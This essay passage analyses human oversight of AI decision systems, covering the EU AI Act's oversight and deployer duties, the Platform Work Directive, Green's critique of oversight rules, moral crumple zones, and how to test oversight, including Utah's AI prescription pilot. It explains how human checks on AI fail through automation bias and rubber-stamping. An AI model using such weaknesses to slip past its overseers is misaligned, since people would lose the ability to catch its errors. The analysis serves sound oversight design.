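*Recital 73*, one of the introductory notes that explain the Act's aims, adds that systems should help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene". Such guidance could save the recruiter from searching hundreds of sound rankings for a bad one. But it also lets the software influence where she looks. If it flags low-confidence rankings, she may pay less attention to mistakes in high-confidence ones, much as the English mammogram readers missed more of the cancers that their AI had not marked.

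Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule puts people in the loop for every decision, whereas for other high-risk systems Article 14 allows an overseer who is on the loop and steps in only when necessary.

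Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, Article 14 covers knowledge and causal power fairly well. It covers attention only through the duty on automation bias, and it does not address the overseer's motives.

### What the deployer must provide

Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The article does not define these words or mention time. A recruiter who has to check 500 rankings an hour has about seven seconds for each, which is too little even with training. A court or regulator could reasonably treat time as part of the necessary support, but the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Two employers using the same software could therefore arrange very different oversight and both believe that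 they comply.

Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed poses a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logs could show that a recruiter approved 500 rankings in ten minutes, but not whether a recruiter who took an hour was thinking about them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

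### Later dates and a weaker training duty

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

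Many older systems will stay exempt for longer, because the duties apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly. In 2030 an employer could therefore still be using ranking software that went on the market in November 2027 without any of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applying, and the provider could still be selling the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission can also limit the oversight requirements for some products if other EU safety law protects people equally well.

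The amendment also weakened the duty on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Legislators thought the old wording was too burdensome, particularly for small companies.

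Under the old wording, a regulator could ask whether staff had learned enough. An employer can now probably comply by offering a reasonable course, even if some people learn little from it. The amendment did not change Article 26, so people who oversee high-risk systems will still have to have the necessary competence. Until December 2027, however, only the weaker literacy duty is in force among these training requirements.

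### Who may suspend a driver's account

Ride-hailing drivers have long worried that software might end their access to work. The EU's Platform Work Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Software can still recommend a suspension. The rule protects self-employed drivers as well as employees.

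The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. These overseers must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing it. Articles 14 and 26 give overseers no such protection, which addresses what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. The protection would be harder to enforce against subtle pressure, such as the monthly meetings that made some of Allegheny's workers feel they were overriding too often. The directive would not cover those workers even in Europe, because a county hotline is not a labour platform.

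At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers and involve their representatives in the evaluation. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, it must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which may mean changing or abandoning the system.

Workers can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and discuss it with a contact person who has the authority to deal with it. If the platform suspends an account, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Many of the drivers in the 2015 study who wrote to Uber or Lyft about an unfair penalty got no useful answer.

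A human decision can still be a rubber stamp. A clerk who confirms 200 suspensions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. A different person who hears the driver's side is more likely to find a mistake. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

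Existing data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions about people. In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for taking such decisions about drivers. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator. Uber's systems had flagged some drivers for possible fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours, and temporarily suspended them. Uber said that these suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation, according to a news report carried by Euronext. The regulator said that a computer had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. Under the directive, even the brief suspensions would need a human decision.

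EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Only four of the 27 did so on time: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and a few already had laws covering parts of the directive. These findings come from a survey by the news site EUobserver, reported in Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

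A directive generally binds companies only through national law, so most drivers cannot yet use these rights against a platform. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late to implement a directive. Simet and Bacciarelli note that it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delaying one on whistle-blowers. Unions warn that some countries may also use the new laws to weaken existing protections, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026).

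### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on criminal risk scores with Chen, thinks such rules can do harm even when organisations obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some banned decisions solely by computer, some stressed that officials could overrule the computer, and some required "meaningful" human involvement, for example that officials understand the system.

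Green first argues that people cannot do what these policies expect. Officials often defer to bad advice, override good advice, and use their discretion in ways that add bias. Explanations and training have not reliably fixed this. A ban on solely automated decisions is also easy to satisfy, because an agency can add an official who approves everything.

The second claim is that oversight rules make flawed tools seem acceptable. If an algorithm is inaccurate or biased, an agency can answer that a person makes the final decision. The agency can then use the tool, the supplier can sell it, and the official gets a task that Green thinks nobody can do well. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score in sentencing, even though the score's maker kept the method secret. It did so partly because judges kept their discretion and would receive written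 warnings about the score's limits. The court did not require evidence that the warnings helped judges recognise a wrong score.

Johannes Walter, a researcher at the Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show, under Green's proposal, that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed human oversight works when people try it. The agency would then publish its case, which the public or its representatives would have to approve. If tests found that officials could not catch the algorithm's serious errors, the agency could not use their oversight to justify adopting it.

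For a child-welfare tool, this would mean testing whether screeners make better decisions with the score than without it before the whole county adopts the tool. The Colorado trial came close to such a test, but it took well over a year and its results were only moderately certain. Many agencies could not afford a trial like that for every tool, and families would have to wait for any benefit. But an agency that hasn't tested whether its safeguard works has little basis for relying on it.

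### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish, the anthropologist who studied Sepsis Watch, argues that a human operator can take the blame for an accident even though they had little control over what the machine did. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame in a similar way, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

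One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went off when the system sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators misread the situation and wrongly cut back the emergency cooling, but the people who designed the control room had made that mistake easy to make.

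A more recent death shows that a human overseer can be blamed even when a machine is driving. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that this inattention caused the crash, but it also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

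The driver was partly to blame, since watching the road was the whole job. But Bainbridge had warned 35 years earlier that people cannot do this kind of job reliably for long. Uber chose to depend on a person doing it, and only the driver faced a criminal penalty.

An oversight rule could create more moral crumple zones by always providing a named person to blame. The AI Act reduces this risk by placing its duties on providers and deployers, but it does not stop an employer from disciplining a recruiter who missed a biased ranking, even if she had only seven seconds to find it. The Platform Work Directive protects overseers from punishment for doing their job. This clearly covers a justified override, but it may not cover an honest failure to notice an error.

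### Replies from defenders of oversight

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that human oversight is only one of its safeguards. The oversight required by Article 14 is meant to address risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include managing risks, using suitable data and achieving an appropriate level of accuracy. A provider therefore cannot lawfully sell an inaccurate tool and rely on the recruiter to correct its errors.

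This answers part of Green's second claim, but only if regulators enforce the other requirements. Under the Act, public bodies and some companies must assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before using it. The assessment must describe the human oversight, but it doesn't have to include the evidence Green wants, a test of whether that oversight works.

Green's first claim is too strong if it means that people can never oversee an algorithm well. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny and Colorado often seem to have used a risk score well, and they had time to consider information that the algorithm lacked. Failures are more common where people have neither the time nor the information, as when testers approved a coding agent's commands one after another. This is a reason for the law to specify working conditions, which Article 26 does only vaguely. Green's main proposal still holds,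 because if oversight works in some places and fails in others, someone has to find out which applies before relying on it.

Oversight can serve purposes other than catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person may be there to explain a decision, treat someone with dignity, take responsibility, or slow the process down. A driver who has lost an account may want to tell someone what happened, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers should say which purpose they have in mind, because each needs a different arrangement. A sympathetic listener can hear the driver out without having the power to restore the account, but improving accuracy takes someone who can find errors, such as an auditor who works from a spreadsheet and never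 speaks to a driver.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, so he borrows safeguards that democracies apply to officials. Overseers would have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, make some decisions collectively and be accountable to others. These measures make it harder for one careless or compromised person to do damage, but they would not help much if all the overseers shared a blind spot or had too little time.

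### Testing whether oversight works

To enforce Article 14, a regulator has to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists and experiments. Checklists take few resources but may not show whether oversight works. Experiments measure whether it works, but they take far more resources and depend on the setting.

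The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has produced a detailed checklist. According to the law firm DLA Piper, it covers whether an organisation has trained users, logs, performance indicators, a way to appeal and a procedure for finding the cause of failures. It also covers whether operators have the authority to override or suspend the system. The checklist would quickly expose sham oversight, such as an overseer with no power to change anything, but an organisation could satisfy every item while its overseers missed most errors.

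An organisation could test its overseers by planting known errors in their normal work, then counting the errors they catch and the good outputs they wrongly reject. Even a fairly large test gives only a rough estimate. If overseers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be from 56 to 81 per cent. The organisation would then have to decide whether that rate is good enough, which depends on how much harm a missed error does.

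The result of an oversight test also goes out of date if the provider updates the system, experienced staff leave, or managers double the workload. Results from rested recruiters at one company are weak evidence of how tired recruiters at another would perform, so it isn't enough for a provider to test oversight once and share the results with its customers. A sensible compromise would be to use checklists for every high-risk system and add planted errors where mistakes are serious or overseers almost never object. The test should be repeated after any major change to the system or the job.

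### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah is unusually specific about what the human overseer must do. Since 5 October 2026, the state has allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

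The table shows the chance that each stage would include at least one wrong prescription for different AI error rates. It assumes one prescription per patient and, for illustration, a weekly sample of 20.

| Stage | Can the physician stop a bad prescription? | Chance of at least one error if 1 in 100 is wrong | Chance of at least one error if 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Yes | 63% | 10% |
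| Next 400 patients | No, but the physician may be able to correct it | 98% | 33% |
| Each weekly sample of 20 | Only by correcting it later | 18% | 2% |

The first stage protects patients best, because the physician is in the loop. It is also good at revealing frequent mistakes. If 5 per cent of prescriptions were wrong, the first 100 would almost certainly include at least one error. But this stage cannot show that the AI is very safe, because even if all 100 prescriptions are correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent.

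These figures also assume that the physician recognises every error. Doctors who checked AI-drafted messages caught only about 30 per cent of errors. If the physician also caught 30 per cent, and one prescription in 100 were wrong, the chance of finding any error in the first stage would fall from 63 to 26 per cent. A record of 100 approvals would then be weak evidence that the AI was ready for less supervision. The physician could strengthen that evidence by choosing a treatment for each patient before seeing the AI's choice.

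A reviewer who has only the information given to the AI may be unable to detect some of its mistakes. A blurred photograph could make another skin condition look like acne, or a patient might not mention that she is pregnant, which rules out some acne treatments. To find these errors, the physician would have to contact some patients or examine them. Acne treatments also usually take weeks to work, so the first 100 patients could all receive prescriptions before anyone knows whether their skin has improved.

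In the second stage, the physician is on the loop and reviews decisions afterwards, but the larger number of cases makes patterns easier to see. Suppose one patient in ten has dark skin and the AI misjudges a tenth of these patients. We would expect one such error in the first stage, which looks like bad luck, and about four in the second. If the physician could be trusted to notice errors and found none among all 500 patients, the true error rate would probably be below 0.6 per cent.

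The weekly sample is useful mainly for noticing that the AI has got worse, for example after an update. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients a week and its error rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent. A weekly sample of 20 would include an error about 64 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent, so a single error would not prove much. If the company investigated whenever four weeks of samples contained three or more errors, it would have a 77 per cent chance of noticing the change within the first four weeks, and about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in any four weeks without a change. About 40 patients would receive a wrong prescription during those first four weeks.

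A random sample is also a poor way to find rare but serious harm, because most of the affected patients will not be in it. Patients and pharmacists therefore need an easy way to report problems. Reviewers should also look at people the AI declined to treat, since checking only prescriptions would never reveal someone it had wrongly turned away.

Loosening supervision in stages is reasonable for a treatment with fairly low risks, and it uses the physician's time where it protects patients most. But reaching the 100th or 500th patient is not in itself evidence of safety. Utah could set an error limit in advance and require the AI to pass a test against it at each of these points. The test could include planted mistakes to check that the physician is catching them.
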